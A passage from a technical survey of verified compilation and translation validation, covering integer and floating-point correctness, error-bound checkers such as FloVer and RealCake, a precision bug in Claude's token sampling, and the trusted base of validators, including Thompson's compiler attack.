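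BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, uses Fiat Cryptography's code for Curve25519 and P-256. *GCD* (2026) points out that BoringSSL still uses a handwritten program for a related calculation, the extended greatest common divisor. Fiat Cryptography has a proved version of the same algorithm, but no proof connects the two, so a difference between them could go unnoticed.

The proofs also stop at the C code. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 program, it gave wrong results because gcc 7.1.1 had miscompiled it. Translation validation can cover some of the later steps. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a project that passes Fiat Cryptography's P-256 code to a superoptimiser, a program that searches for faster equivalent code. A verified checker then compares the result with the original.

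### AutoCorres: from words back to integers

AutoCorres, the tool that Greenaway and colleagues extended, takes existing C code and produces a simpler version that uses unlimited integers, along with a proof that the C code refines it. People can then verify the simpler version. This could save a lot of work, since about a quarter of the seL4 kernel's 30,000-line proof library dealt with word arithmetic.

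The translation depends on a precise definition of when a word represents an integer. Let f be the function that converts a word to its ordinary numerical value. A word c represents an integer a under a condition P if

P implies a = f(c)

AutoCorres builds up P as it works through an expression. For the midpoint of two unsigned integers, it proceeds as follows:

1. The inputs l and r need no condition.
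2. The sum l + r adds the condition l + r ≤ 4,294,967,295.
3. Division by 2 adds nothing, because dividing unsigned words gives the same answer as dividing integers.

The simpler program therefore checks that l + r ≤ 4,294,967,295 and then returns (l + r) / 2. If the check fails, the program fails, and the refinement theorem gives no guarantee. Anyone who relies on the theorem must first prove that the check always succeeds. With unsigned words, 2,000,000,000 and 2,100,000,000 pass, but 2,200,000,000 and 2,100,000,000 do not, and the C code would return 2,516,352 for that second pair.

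Signed integers are easier because C already forbids them to overflow. Anyone verifying the C code has to prove that they don't, so AutoCorres can reuse the same conditions.

Later proofs are easier over natural numbers than in word arithmetic. Greenaway and colleagues asked three experienced verification engineers to prove, in word arithmetic, that the midpoint of l and r is at least l and less than r when l < r. The engineers took a median of 10 minutes, whereas Isabelle/HOL proves the same result over natural numbers automatically.

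The abstraction is unsuitable for code that relies on integer wraparound. In C, x + y < x is a valid test for overflow if x and y are unsigned. After the translation, the user would have to prove that x + y never overflows, which defeats the purpose of the test. AutoCorres therefore lets users turn the abstraction off for individual functions or add a proved rule that translates this test into x + y > 4,294,967,295.

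### Running out of memory

Finite memory causes the same problem for whole programs. If a program needs more memory than the computer has, no compiler can make it behave exactly as its source specifies.

CakeML is a verified compiler for an ML-family language whose lists, arrays and integers can be any size. Its correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves like the source, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. Myreen (2021) calls this exception an "irritating get-out clause" in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*. The exception is like the run-time check for overflow, which also replaces a wrong answer with an early stop. EquiVM's theorems about smart contracts make a similar exception for running out of gas.

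An early stop is acceptable only if the program does nothing wrong before it stops and users can distinguish the stop from a normal finish. Under those conditions, the exception preserves *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. For example, if the source never sends a payment twice, neither does the target. The exception does not preserve *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens, because the target may stop before answering its first request even if the source answers every one. The exception also doesn't limit memory use, so a compiler could make every program use a hundred times as much memory and still satisfy the theorem.

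The CakeML project dealt with this by adding a *space cost semantics*, which describes how much memory a source program uses once CakeML has compiled it. Users can then prove a memory limit for a particular program. The project has proved the cost semantics sound for its compiler, so a program that fits in the available memory according to the semantics will not stop early for lack of it. Liveness properties of the source then carry over to the machine code. This approach requires another proof for each program, and the result depends on how the CakeML compiler stores data.

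Some programs have no such limit. With multi-word integers, the version of MUX that counts upwards would never wrap around, but its numbers would slowly outgrow any fixed amount of memory. A limit for a stated running time is still possible. At a thousand iterations a second, a signed 64-bit word would not overflow for about 292 million years.

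## When real numbers become floating-point numbers

A program that uses machine integers gives the right answer as long as every value stays in range. Real numbers are harder because most have infinitely many digits. A processor stores a nearby *floating-point number* instead, so most steps of a calculation introduce a small error even when every value is in range. A validator therefore needs a rule for how far the target's results may differ from the source's. The strictest rule requires identical results, but it rejects many optimisations that users want.

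### Why the order of additions matters

Most processors follow a floating-point standard called IEEE-754. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) reviews the standard and lists many ways programmers misjudge it. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and a power of two. *Double precision*, the usual format for scientific work, has 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits. Its largest finite value is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The format also includes infinities, positive and negative zeros, and *NaN* ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0 / 0.

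The standard requires each basic operation to give the exact result, rounded to a floating-point number. By default, the processor rounds to the nearest one. If two are equally near, it takes the one whose last bit is 0. A single operation is therefore as accurate as the format allows, but the result of several operations depends on their order.

None of the numbers in the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 has an exact double-precision form. The stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 are slightly too large, and the stored value of 0.3 is slightly too small. The table gives each step of the two possible groupings to 20 decimal places.

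| Step | Exact sum of the stored values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.30000000000000001665 | 0.30000000000000004441 |
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.60000000000000003331 | 0.60000000000000008882 |
| 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.50000000000000000000 | 0.50000000000000000000 |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.60000000000000000555 | 0.59999999999999997780 |

Most languages print the first total as 0.6000000000000001 and the second as 0.6. Suppose the program tests whether the total is greater than 0.6, which is stored as 0.59999999999999997780. The test succeeds for the first grouping and fails for the second. A compiler that regroups the sum changes the total by only about 10⁻¹⁶, but this makes the program take a different branch.

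The difference can also be much larger. In double precision, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ is 0, because 10²⁰ + 1 rounds back to 10²⁰. If the program subtracts first, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

### How compilers change the result

Compilers often regroup sums to use *vector instructions*, which perform several operations at once. Monniaux describes a loop that adds up an array. A processor that can do two additions at a time runs this loop faster if the compiler sums the even and odd positions separately and adds the two totals at the end. Intel's compiler made this change by default, even though the C standard forbids it. Test versions of gcc 4.2 made it only if the user asked for unsafe optimisations.

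A *fused multiply-add* instruction computes x × y + z and rounds once, at the end, whereas separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The fused version is faster and usually more accurate, but can give a different answer. For example, if x = y = 1 + 2⁻²⁷ and z = −(1 + 2⁻²⁶), the exact product x × y is 1 + 2⁻²⁶ + 2⁻⁵⁴. A separate multiplication rounds away the last term, so adding z gives 0. The fused instruction keeps that term and returns 2⁻⁵⁴. C compilers may fuse operations, and gcc 3.3 did so for PowerPC processors only when optimisation was on.

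*Fast-math* options let a compiler rewrite formulas as though floating-point numbers were real numbers. The compiler may also assume that NaN and infinity never occur. It can then replace x − x with 0, although x − x is NaN if x is NaN or infinite. Monniaux also gives two ways to compute the minimum of two numbers. "If x < y then x, otherwise y" returns 1 when x is NaN and y is 1, because any < or > comparison with NaN is false. "If x > y then y, otherwise x" returns NaN for the same inputs. With fast-math on, gcc compiled both to the same instruction.

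Results can change even if the compiler doesn't rewrite any formula. Older x86 processors calculate in 80-bit registers, which hold more significant bits and much larger numbers than double precision. Suppose v is 10³⁰⁸ and a program computes (v × v) / v. In double precision, v × v overflows to infinity, so the answer is infinity. An 80-bit register can hold v × v, so the answer is 10³⁰⁸. In one such program, gcc 4.0.1 kept the product in a register when optimising but otherwise stored it in memory as a double, so the two builds printed different answers. Adding a statement that prints an intermediate value could also change the final result, because it forced the compiler to move that value to memory.

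### Four definitions of agreement

A validator can define agreement between floating-point programs in four main ways. The table describes each and gives the mistakes it can lead to.

| Definition | What it requires | Correct targets it may reject | Incorrect targets it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same bits in every result | Regrouped or fused code whose small error the user would accept | None, if the model matches the machine |
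| Uninterpreted operations | The same operations on the same inputs | Code that gives the same bits by other operations, such as x + x for x × 2 | Code whose operations round differently from the source's |
| Real arithmetic | Formulas that are equal for real numbers | Code that relies on rounding, such as 10²⁰ in place of 10²⁰ + 1 | Regrouped code, however large its error |
| Bounded error | Results within a stated distance of the exact answer | Code whose true error is small but hard to prove small | Code that stays within the bound but later takes the wrong branch |

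Whether a target program is correct depends on what the source means. If the source is a C program that specifies IEEE-754 operations, regrouping a sum is a miscompilation. If the source describes a calculation with real numbers, neither grouping of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives the exact result, but either may be accurate enough.

### Requiring the same bits

CompCert requires exact agreement. *Verified compilation of floating-point computations* (Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues, 2015) extends the Coq library Flocq to define IEEE-754 arithmetic, then proves that CompCert preserves the behaviour of floating-point programs. No verified compiler had such a proof before. On x86 processors, CompCert avoids the problem with 80-bit registers by using the newer SSE2 instructions, which can round each result directly to double precision.

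An exact definition still allows some optimisations. A compiler may replace x × 2 with x + x, because both give the same result for every x, including infinity. But it may not replace x + 0 with x, because if x is negative zero, x + 0 is positive zero, and dividing 1 by these two zeros gives opposite infinities.

Alive2 also models IEEE-754 arithmetic, using an SMT solver's built-in floating-point theory. LLVM programs can contain fast-math flags, which relax the rules for individual instructions. According to an LLVM blog post (2019), compilation used to have two main modes, fast and precise, but developers had been moving towards finer control. One flag makes the result poison if a NaN occurs. If x − x carries this flag, replacing it with 0 is an ordinary refinement, because the target may return anything where the source returns poison. An earlier tool from the same family found seven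 wrong optimisations in LLVM, although it checked only optimisations involving signed zeros, NaNs and infinities. *LifeJacket* (2016) presents another automatic checker for LLVM's precise floating-point optimisations.

Exact checks take a lot of computation because the logic of floating-point circuits is irregular. Two double-precision inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and Monniaux doubts that an exhaustive method could handle whole numerical algorithms. The checker's model of floating-point arithmetic also has to match the machine and its software libraries. IEEE-754 does not specify functions such as sine, so libraries compute them differently. Monniaux computed the sine of 14,885,392,687 on two systems and got results that differed by about 11.5 per cent.

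Uninterpreted functions avoid most of this work, but only if the source and target operations are the same. Axon's proofs use this method, with axioms that each floating-point operation in the source language is identical to the machine's and that addition is commutative. However, Rinard acknowledges that Axon's model of the processor rounds twice for fused multiply-add, while the real instruction rounds once. Axon's checker could therefore accept a fusion that is correct in the model but changes the 0 in the earlier example to 2⁻⁵⁴ on the real processor.

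Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes proofs easier still, because the usual laws of algebra hold. But the validator then treats both groupings of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 as equal, and would accept a target that returned 0 instead of the correct 1 in the example with 10²⁰. Monniaux considers this approach risky for proving programs correct but potentially useful for finding bugs.

### Letting the source allow several results

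Fast-math can be compatible with verified compilation, even though it changes results on purpose, because a fast-math optimisation can be a correct refinement if the source allows several numerical results.

*Icing* (Becker, Darulova and colleagues, 2019) presents a small language based on this principle and connects it to CakeML. Programmers mark the parts of a program where fast-math is acceptable. In those parts, an expression has a set of permitted results, one for each way of applying the allowed rewrites and then calculating under IEEE-754. The rewrites include regrouping, reordering and fusing operations. The semantics keeps expressions as formulas instead of calculating them immediately, so that they can be rewritten.

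If 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is in a marked part of the source and regrouping is allowed, both 0.6000000000000001 and 0.6 are correct results. The target may return either one, and it may take either branch of a marked test for whether the sum is greater than 0.6. In an unmarked part, only the result of the original grouping is correct.

Some rewrites need a further condition. The compiler can remove a check for NaN only if it can show that the value is never NaN. Replacing x × (y + z) with x × y + x × z creates two copies of x. If x is itself a formula, later optimisations could change one copy but not the other, so Icing allows the rewrite only when no branch depends on the result.

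Icing's correctness theorem does not limit the error. Suppose a marked expression computes (10²⁰ + (−10²⁰)) + 1, which equals 1. Regrouping gives 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1), which is 0 in double precision. Icing permits this result because it comes from an allowed rewrite. This definition of correctness therefore suits users who already know that their program tolerates such changes, but an engine controller also needs a limit on the error.

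Researchers have done less to formalise fast-math in LLVM. In *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025) report a preliminary proof of the fused multiply-add optimisation for a single block of code that computes a × b + c. They plan to extend it to more program features and other fast-math optimisations.

### Bounding the distance from the exact answer

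For a source that describes a calculation with real numbers, a validator can replace equality with a bound on the error. Let f be the source formula and f̃ the floating-point program. If x is an input, let x̃ be its stored value. The target is correct to within ε on the interval from a to b if

|f(x) − f̃(x̃)| ≤ ε for every x from a to b

The interval is necessary because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so without limits on the inputs there is usually no limit on the error. Unlike equality, this relation weakens when translations follow one another. If each of two steps changes a result by at most ε, together they may change it by 2ε, and a longer chain may change it by more.

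To calculate a bound, a tool needs a simple rule for rounding. Let u be 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a basic operation in double precision,

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u

The rule fails when a result is too large for the format or extremely close to zero, so the tool must handle those cases separately.

Rosa and Daisy, two compilers for programs written with real numbers, calculate bounds on rounding error in two steps. They first find the range of each intermediate value, because a number's size limits its rounding error. Then, starting from the inputs, they add each operation's own rounding error to the errors carried over from its operands. For an addition, the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the two numbers and the new rounding error.

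The example is (x + y) + z, with each input between 0 and 1. The table leaves out terms in u², which are too small to matter here, although a real tool includes them.

| Expression | Range | Inherited error | New rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y or z | 0 to 1 | 0 | u | u |
| x + y | 0 to 2 | 2u | 2u | 4u |
| (x + y) + z | 0 to 3 | 5u | 3u | 8u |

The final 8u is about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound for x + (y + z) is the same, so a validator with ε = 10⁻¹⁵ accepts both groupings. For 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, the first grouping is off by about 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the second by about 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound is at least ten times larger than either error, partly because it must hold for every input in the range.

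### FloVer: checking the bound for each program

A bug in the analysis could produce an error bound that is too small. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (Becker, Zyuzin and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents FloVer, a separate checker proved correct in both Coq and HOL4. Daisy supplies a certificate that contains the formula, the input ranges, the number format of each variable, and a claimed range and error bound for every intermediate result, but the certificate doesn't have to include a proof.

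FloVer goes through the formula and makes four checks:

1. The number formats are consistent.
2. Each claimed range contains every value that exact arithmetic could produce.
3. Each claimed error bound is at least as large as the one FloVer calculates.
4. No floating-point result can overflow or become NaN.

If all four succeed, FloVer's correctness theorem guarantees that the program finishes with an ordinary number and that its error is within the claimed bound. In the example above, FloVer would accept a claimed bound of 9u for the complete sum, since it calculates a bound of just over 8u.

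FloVer would reject a claim of 5u, although that claim is true. The rounding rule allows an error of up to u for an input just below 1, but floating-point numbers there are so close together that the actual error is at most u/2. The first addition adds at most u and the second at most 2u, so the total is at most 4.5u. FloVer's simpler rule overestimates each of these errors, which is safe but causes a false alarm.

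Other false alarms come from overestimated ranges. Simple interval arithmetic, like Fiat Cryptography's range analysis, ignores connections between variables. FloVer's Coq version can also use *affine arithmetic*, which tracks these connections and so computes, for example, that x − x is 0. It is exact for sums and differences but still overestimates the ranges of products.

The checker found a bug in how Daisy handled division. Daisy checked that the exact value of the divisor could never be zero, but it did not check the rounded value. If the exact divisor is at least 10⁻¹⁷ and its error may be 10⁻¹⁶, the rounded divisor could still be zero. Daisy's error bound assumed no division by zero, so it was invalid in such cases.

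FloVer's bounds were usually close to those of FPTaylor, one of the most accurate tools at the time, but its bound for one turbine calculation was more than five times larger. Checking the largest benchmark, which had 269 operations, took almost five hours in HOL4 and about two minutes in Coq. Becker and colleagues used CakeML to turn the HOL4 version into a verified binary, which checked the same benchmark in 1.1 seconds.

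### Fast-math with a guaranteed error

RealCake, an extension of CakeML, combines this check with fast-math optimisation. Becker, Rabe and colleagues call its correctness condition *error refinement* (*Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML*, 2022). This condition lets the compiler change the result of a marked calculation as long as the new result stays within a chosen distance of the exact answer.

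Their main example is a controller for a jet engine's compressor. The controller has two inputs, the first between 0 and 5 and the second between −20 and 5. A proof in control theory shows that the exact formula keeps the engine stable even with a certain amount of error. For the example, the researchers allow a rounding error of 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03. RealCake processes the controller as follows:

1. The optimiser rewrites the formula, for example by replacing x₁ × x₁ + 1 with a fused multiply-add. It also produces a proof that its result is one that the relaxed source semantics permits.
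2. The error analysis calculates a bound for the optimised formula and checks that it is at most 2⁻⁵.
3. CakeML compiles the formula to machine code, and its existing correctness theorem covers this step.
4. RealCake combines these results into one theorem about the binary.

The theorem guarantees that, for any inputs in the stated ranges, the program prints a number within 2⁻⁵ of the exact value of the original formula. If the analysis can't establish the bound, the optimised version has no accuracy theorem, even if its true error is small.

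Becker and colleagues tested RealCake on 51 short numerical programs. The fast-math rewrites improved performance by an average of 3 per cent and at most 16 per cent. Another optimisation, which changes how programs handle constants, improved it by an average of 83 per cent without fast-math. For short programs like these, strict IEEE-754 arithmetic may be only slightly slower than fast-math. Fast-math could help more with long sums that vector instructions can speed up, but RealCake's error analysis doesn't cover general loops.

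### Loops and branches

FloVer handles only *straight-line code*, in which the program performs a fixed sequence of operations without loops or conditionals. In a loop, each iteration begins with the error left by the previous one. Suppose an iteration multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most r of its own. If eₙ is the error after n iterations, then

eₙ₊₁ ≤ L × eₙ + r

If L is less than 1, old errors shrink and the total error settles at no more than r / (1 − L). With L = 1/2, for example, the total never exceeds 2r if the first error is below 2r. If L is 1, the bound grows by r at each iteration. If L is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially, and even a tiny initial error can eventually become larger than the answer itself.

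A simple loop shows how quickly this can happen. It starts with 0.1 and repeatedly doubles the number, dropping any whole-number part. With exact arithmetic, the sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 repeats forever, and the value after 55 steps is 0.8. In double precision, these operations cause no rounding, so the only error is in the stored value of 0.1, which is too large by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Each step doubles that error, and after 55 steps the computed value is exactly 0 and stays there.

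Controllers often run in an endless loop, but their designers can usually keep rounding errors from accumulating. As Becker and colleagues explain in the RealCake paper, the validator bounds the error of one iteration, and a separate argument from control theory shows that the whole system remains stable despite errors of that size. In effect, the controller corrects earlier errors as it runs. Other loops need their own argument, and the paper describes error bounds for general loops and conditionals as an open research problem.

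A branch can turn a small rounding error into a large difference in behaviour. If a program tests whether the sum of three numbers between 0 and 1 is greater than 0.6, the test is reliable only if the exact sum differs from 0.6 by more than about 10⁻¹⁵. If the sum is closer than that, rounding may send the program down the wrong branch. This does little harm if the branches give nearly the same result there. An absolute-value function, for example, switches from −x to x at zero, where both are zero. But if one branch opens a valve and the other closes it, a small bound on the error in the sum doesn't limit the difference in behaviour.

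Monniaux found a similar fault in code adapted from a real safety-critical system. The code converts any angle to the equivalent angle between −180 and 180 degrees. It adds 180, divides by 360, rounds down to a whole number and subtracts that many full turns from the original angle. The largest double below 180 should be returned unchanged, but adding 180 to it gives a sum that rounds up to exactly 360, so the code subtracts a full turn and returns a number slightly below −180. If the program uses this number to index a table, it may read the memory just before the table.

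On an older x86 processor, the fault appeared when gcc compiled the code without optimisation but disappeared with optimisation, because the total then stayed in an 80-bit register. Monniaux noticed it when the static analyser Astrée could not confirm that the result was always in range. He tried to prove that the code was correct and, when that failed, began looking for a counterexample. Tests at the boundary and slightly to either side had missed the fault because they did not include the next floating-point number. Monniaux estimates that a device running this code 100,000 times a second on random angles would fail about once in 4,000 years. At that rate, one of 100,000 such devices would fail about every two weeks.

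To handle a threshold like this, a validator can prove that both branches give similar answers near it, or add a side condition that excludes inputs too close to it. The source can also allow either branch within a stated margin, if the rest of the system works with both.

### Tensor programs and a fault at Anthropic

Neural networks depend on *tensor programs*, which do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. A matrix multiplication, for instance, consists of many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) divides these sums among thousands of threads, so a fast GPU program, or *kernel*, usually groups the additions differently from the source program. A validator that required the two programs' outputs to match bit for bit would reject most such kernels.

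Checkers can avoid this problem by assuming exact arithmetic. Mirage, a tool that searches for faster tensor programs, compares a candidate with the original by running both on random inputs from finite fields, which are number systems without rounding. If the results match, the two programs very probably compute the same formula. But the comparison doesn't cover the candidate's floating-point errors.

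Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Programs usually subtract the largest score from all of them first, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. A checker that assumes real numbers would therefore accept a kernel that left out the subtraction. For two scores of 1,000, the original kernel returns two probabilities of 0.5. In the new kernel, e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large for double precision and becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. An error bound over a stated range of scores would rule this out, but FloVer doesn't support exponentials.

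Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how rounding affected the company's language model, Claude, in ordinary use. Claude generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. On Google's TPU processors, it calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16. But the processors work natively with 32-bit numbers, and by default the XLA compiler may use the higher precision wherever this is faster. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes gave different results. The most probable token could then be excluded from the tokens Claude chose among.

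Suppose the highest probability is 0.3, for which the nearest bf16 number is 0.30078125. If one operation stores the maximum in bf16 while another keeps the token's probability in 32 bits, a test for tokens at least as probable as the maximum will reject the most probable token. The error comes from comparing values in different formats, even though each value is accurate enough for its format.

Anthropic noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote this part of the code to deal with the precision problem directly and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in an operation that quickly finds an approximate list of the most probable tokens. The operation was supposed to be inaccurate only for improbable tokens, but for some combinations of settings it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude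 Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to two other models.

The bug was hard to reproduce because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual evaluations also didn't show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company eventually switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a slight loss of efficiency.

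The two faults need different checks. An approximate operation that returns completely wrong results violates any reasonable error bound, so a validator that covered the failing settings should reject it. The precision mismatch is harder to catch with error bounds, because each operation could pass its own check with a small bound. A validator would also have to require that both sides of the comparison use the same rounded value, or prove that the most probable token is kept whichever value each operation uses.

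## Making sure the validator itself is right

The user can rely on a validator's proof that an output is correct only if the definitions of both languages are right, as well as the validator, the tools that built it and the processor that ran it. Together these form the *trusted base*. As Kumar (2016) explains in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, the term comes from computer security, where it means the parts of a system on which the security of the whole depends.

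### What an accepted output depends on

The table gives one possible error in each part of the trusted base, and a way to find it.

| Part | Error that could cause a false acceptance | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Source semantics | The model leaves overflow undefined, but the language requires wraparound | Compare the model with the language standard and with test programs |
| Target semantics | The model rounds twice where the processor rounds once | Run the same instructions on a real processor |
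| Condition generator | It omits the condition that memory must match when a function returns | Give the validator translations with deliberate errors |
| Solver or proof kernel | It misses a counterexample or accepts an invalid proof | Use a second solver or kernel |
| Compiled validator | The validator's own compiler turned a comparison into one that always succeeds | Build the validator with a different compiler |
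| Processor | One core occasionally gives a wrong result | Repeat the check on another machine |

People usually find errors that make a validator too strict, because they investigate the false alarms these errors cause. An error that makes the validator too lenient produces the same verdict as a successful check, so nobody has a reason to look for it until the accepted program behaves incorrectly.

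Testing helps less for a validator than for most software. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, point out that correct translations are plentiful, but a comprehensive set of incorrect ones is hard to assemble. Developers can insert errors by hand, but only the kinds they have thought of. A compiler bug can also go undetected if the validator has a matching bug. This is unlikely when the two programs use different algorithms, but more likely when their developers have misread the same rule of the language.

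### A validator with a proof

Tristan and Leroy removed the validator's algorithm from the trusted base by proving it correct. They treat the validator as a function V that takes a source S and a target T and returns true or false. They then prove, for every S and T, that

if V(S, T) = true, then T preserves the behaviour of S

Here, "preserves" means that whenever S has well-defined behaviour and finishes with a result, T finishes with the same result. The theorem covers every pair of programs, so it doesn't matter how the generator found T. A compiler that emits T only when V returns true is therefore a verified compiler, even if nobody has proved anything about the generator. Tristan and Leroy had to write V in the restricted language of the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), where every function must provably terminate. The generator can be written in any language and can use methods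 that sometimes produce wrong code.

They applied this idea to *instruction scheduling*, an optimisation that reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. For example:

| Original order | New order |
|---|---|
| a = load(p) | a = load(p) |
| b = a + 1 | c = x × y |
| c = x × y | b = a + 1 |

In the original order, the processor may have to wait for the load before it can do the addition. The new order lets it do the multiplication while it waits. The validator runs both blocks symbolically and gets the same results, with b equal to load(p) + 1 and c equal to x × y, where p, x and y stand for the starting values. If the scheduler had moved the addition above the load, b would have been the starting value of a plus 1, and the validator would have rejected the block.

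A validator that compares only final values can miss a crash. Suppose the source sets x to 1, while the target first computes x / 0 and then sets x to 1. The final values match, but the target crashes. The validator therefore also records every calculation and memory access that a block performs. It accepts the target only if the final values match and every operation in the target's record is also in the source's.

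The proof for a single block depends on two lemmas. The first is that in any completed run of a block, every recorded operation succeeds and the resulting values are the ones symbolic execution predicts. The second is that if all the recorded operations succeed from a given starting state, the block runs to completion. If the source block completes, then by the first lemma all its recorded operations succeed. These include all the target's operations, so by the second lemma the target completes too. Applying the first lemma to both blocks shows that they end in the same state.

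A second validator handles *trace scheduling*, which can also move an instruction past a branch if it puts a copy on the other path. To compare the code before and after scheduling, the validator needs each function as a set of trees that contain the possible paths. Tristan and Leroy wrote another small validator to check each conversion to trees, and proved this validator correct instead of the conversion itself. A faulty conversion could send the check into an endless loop, so it stops, even if unfinished, after as many steps as the function has instructions.

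The project took one person-year. Its 10,757 lines consist of 3,463 lines of algorithms and language definitions and 7,294 lines of proofs. The trees account for almost a third of the total. Tristan and Leroy believed that proving the schedulers themselves correct would have been much harder, but they didn't try.

### What the proof leaves out

The 2008 theorem covers only runs that finish. If the source runs forever, the theorem allows the target to do anything, including crash, so it guarantees nothing for a controller meant to run in an endless loop. Tristan and Leroy attribute this restriction to their style of semantics, which describes each function call by its final result, and they planned to replace that style.

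The restriction matters more for optimisations that move code across loops. *Verified Validation of Lazy Code Motion* (2009) covers an optimisation that avoids repeated calculations by moving them to earlier points in the program. Suppose a loop might never end and the program computes 100 / d after it. If the optimiser moves the division above the loop and d is 0, the target crashes where the source would have kept running. Comparing final values can't catch this error, because a source program stuck in the loop never produces any. The 2009 validator therefore checks for *anticipability*, meaning that the source is certain to perform the calculation later anyway. The division fails this check because the loop might prevent the source from reaching it.

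The scheduling proof also doesn't limit how long the validator takes. On most of the test programs, validation took about as long as scheduling or a few times longer. But for an implementation of AES encryption, list scheduling took 56 milliseconds and validation took 550. One possible cause is that the validator compares symbolic expressions in full, even when they contain many copies of the same part. If a block sets r1 to r0 + r0, then r2 to r1 + r1 and so on, each line doubles the number of copies of r0 in the expression, and after 30 lines there are more than a billion. Storing each repeated part once would avoid this, but Coq had no suitable library at the time.

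Lastly, the theorem is about the validator's definition in Coq, not the program that runs. Coq translated the definition into the programming language Caml, and an ordinary compiler turned the result into machine code. Both steps remain in the trusted base.

### Why developers prove soundness but not completeness

A validator is *sound* if it accepts only correct translations, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. Tristan and Leroy proved their validators sound. They believed, but did not prove, that the validators were also complete for the kinds of reordering they were designed for.

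No sound validator can be complete for arbitrary programs, but one may be complete for a narrow class of changes. Tristan and Leroy mention a validator for register allocation whose developers claim it raises no false alarms. However, a proof that a validator accepts everything a particular generator produces would have to describe what the generator does. Developers might then have to repair the proof whenever they change the generator, which they hoped to avoid by checking outputs.

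Such a proof is also less necessary, because ordinary use reveals false alarms. Tristan and Leroy tried their validators on about a dozen programs, and both accepted every scheduled program. They acknowledge that this is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. More tests of this kind would improve the estimate but do little to establish soundness.

A validator with a soundness proof still needs testing, because a validator that always returns false is also sound. Tristan and Leroy's validators caught all the errors the two inserted by hand and a real bug in their first trace scheduler.

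### Large solvers and small checkers

Many validators pass their conditions to an SMT solver, which then becomes part of the trusted base. Solvers are large programs with many specialised shortcuts, and their developers keep changing them to make them faster. If a solver returns a false counterexample, the validator can run both programs on it and discover the mistake. But if the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the validator has nothing to run and accepts the output.

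Solvers have given other wrong answers besides the one from Dynamo's solver. In 2020 Winterer, Zhang and Su reported a year of testing the solvers Z3 and CVC4 with automatically altered formulas, in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*. Developers confirmed 819 separate bugs. Many were crashes and other failures that are harmless for validation, but some were *soundness bugs*, in which the solver gave the wrong verdict.

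One remedy is to have a smaller program check the solver's proofs. The seL4 researchers worked towards this with Isabelle/HOL. The main drawback is that the solver's proofs can be very long.

Many proof assistants apply the same principle to all their code. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which goes back to a prover called LCF. The prover has a data type for theorems, and only the functions in its kernel can create values of that type. One kernel function, for example, takes the theorems x = y and y = z and returns the theorem x = z. Users can write elaborate search programs on top of the kernel, but the programming language ensures that those programs can create theorems only by calling kernel functions.

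Kernels have bugs too. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues estimate that Coq has had about one critical bug a year, meaning a bug that could let someone prove a false statement. They attribute these bugs to the many unwritten assumptions that an efficient kernel relies on, which later changes can easily break. They responded by writing a checker for Coq's logic and proving it correct in Coq.

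A kernel bug does not necessarily invalidate existing proofs, because triggering it may require an unusual combination of features that nobody would use by accident. But a language model that makes thousands of proof attempts and keeps whatever the kernel accepts could trigger the bug without anyone intending it to. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written kernel makes this much less likely to go unnoticed, because both kernels would have to accept the same false proof.

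### Thompson's attack

A proved validator still has to run as machine code, and some compiler has to produce that code. The compiler may simply have a bug, like the version of gcc that miscompiled Fiat Cryptography's proved code. Ken Thompson described a more troubling possibility in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler usually compiles its own next version, and an attacker can use this to hide a change that appears in no source code:

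1. The attacker alters the compiler's source so that it recognises a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords at login, and secretly adds a way in.
2. The attacker adds a second alteration, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both alterations into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs the binary and restores the original source.

Anyone who reads the source will now find nothing wrong, but if they compile it with the installed binary, the new compiler will contain both alterations, as will every later version built this way. The same trick would work against a validator. A corrupted compiler could recognise the validator's source and produce a binary that accepts any program containing a secret marker. The validator's soundness proof would still be valid because it concerns only the source.

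### Diverse double-compiling

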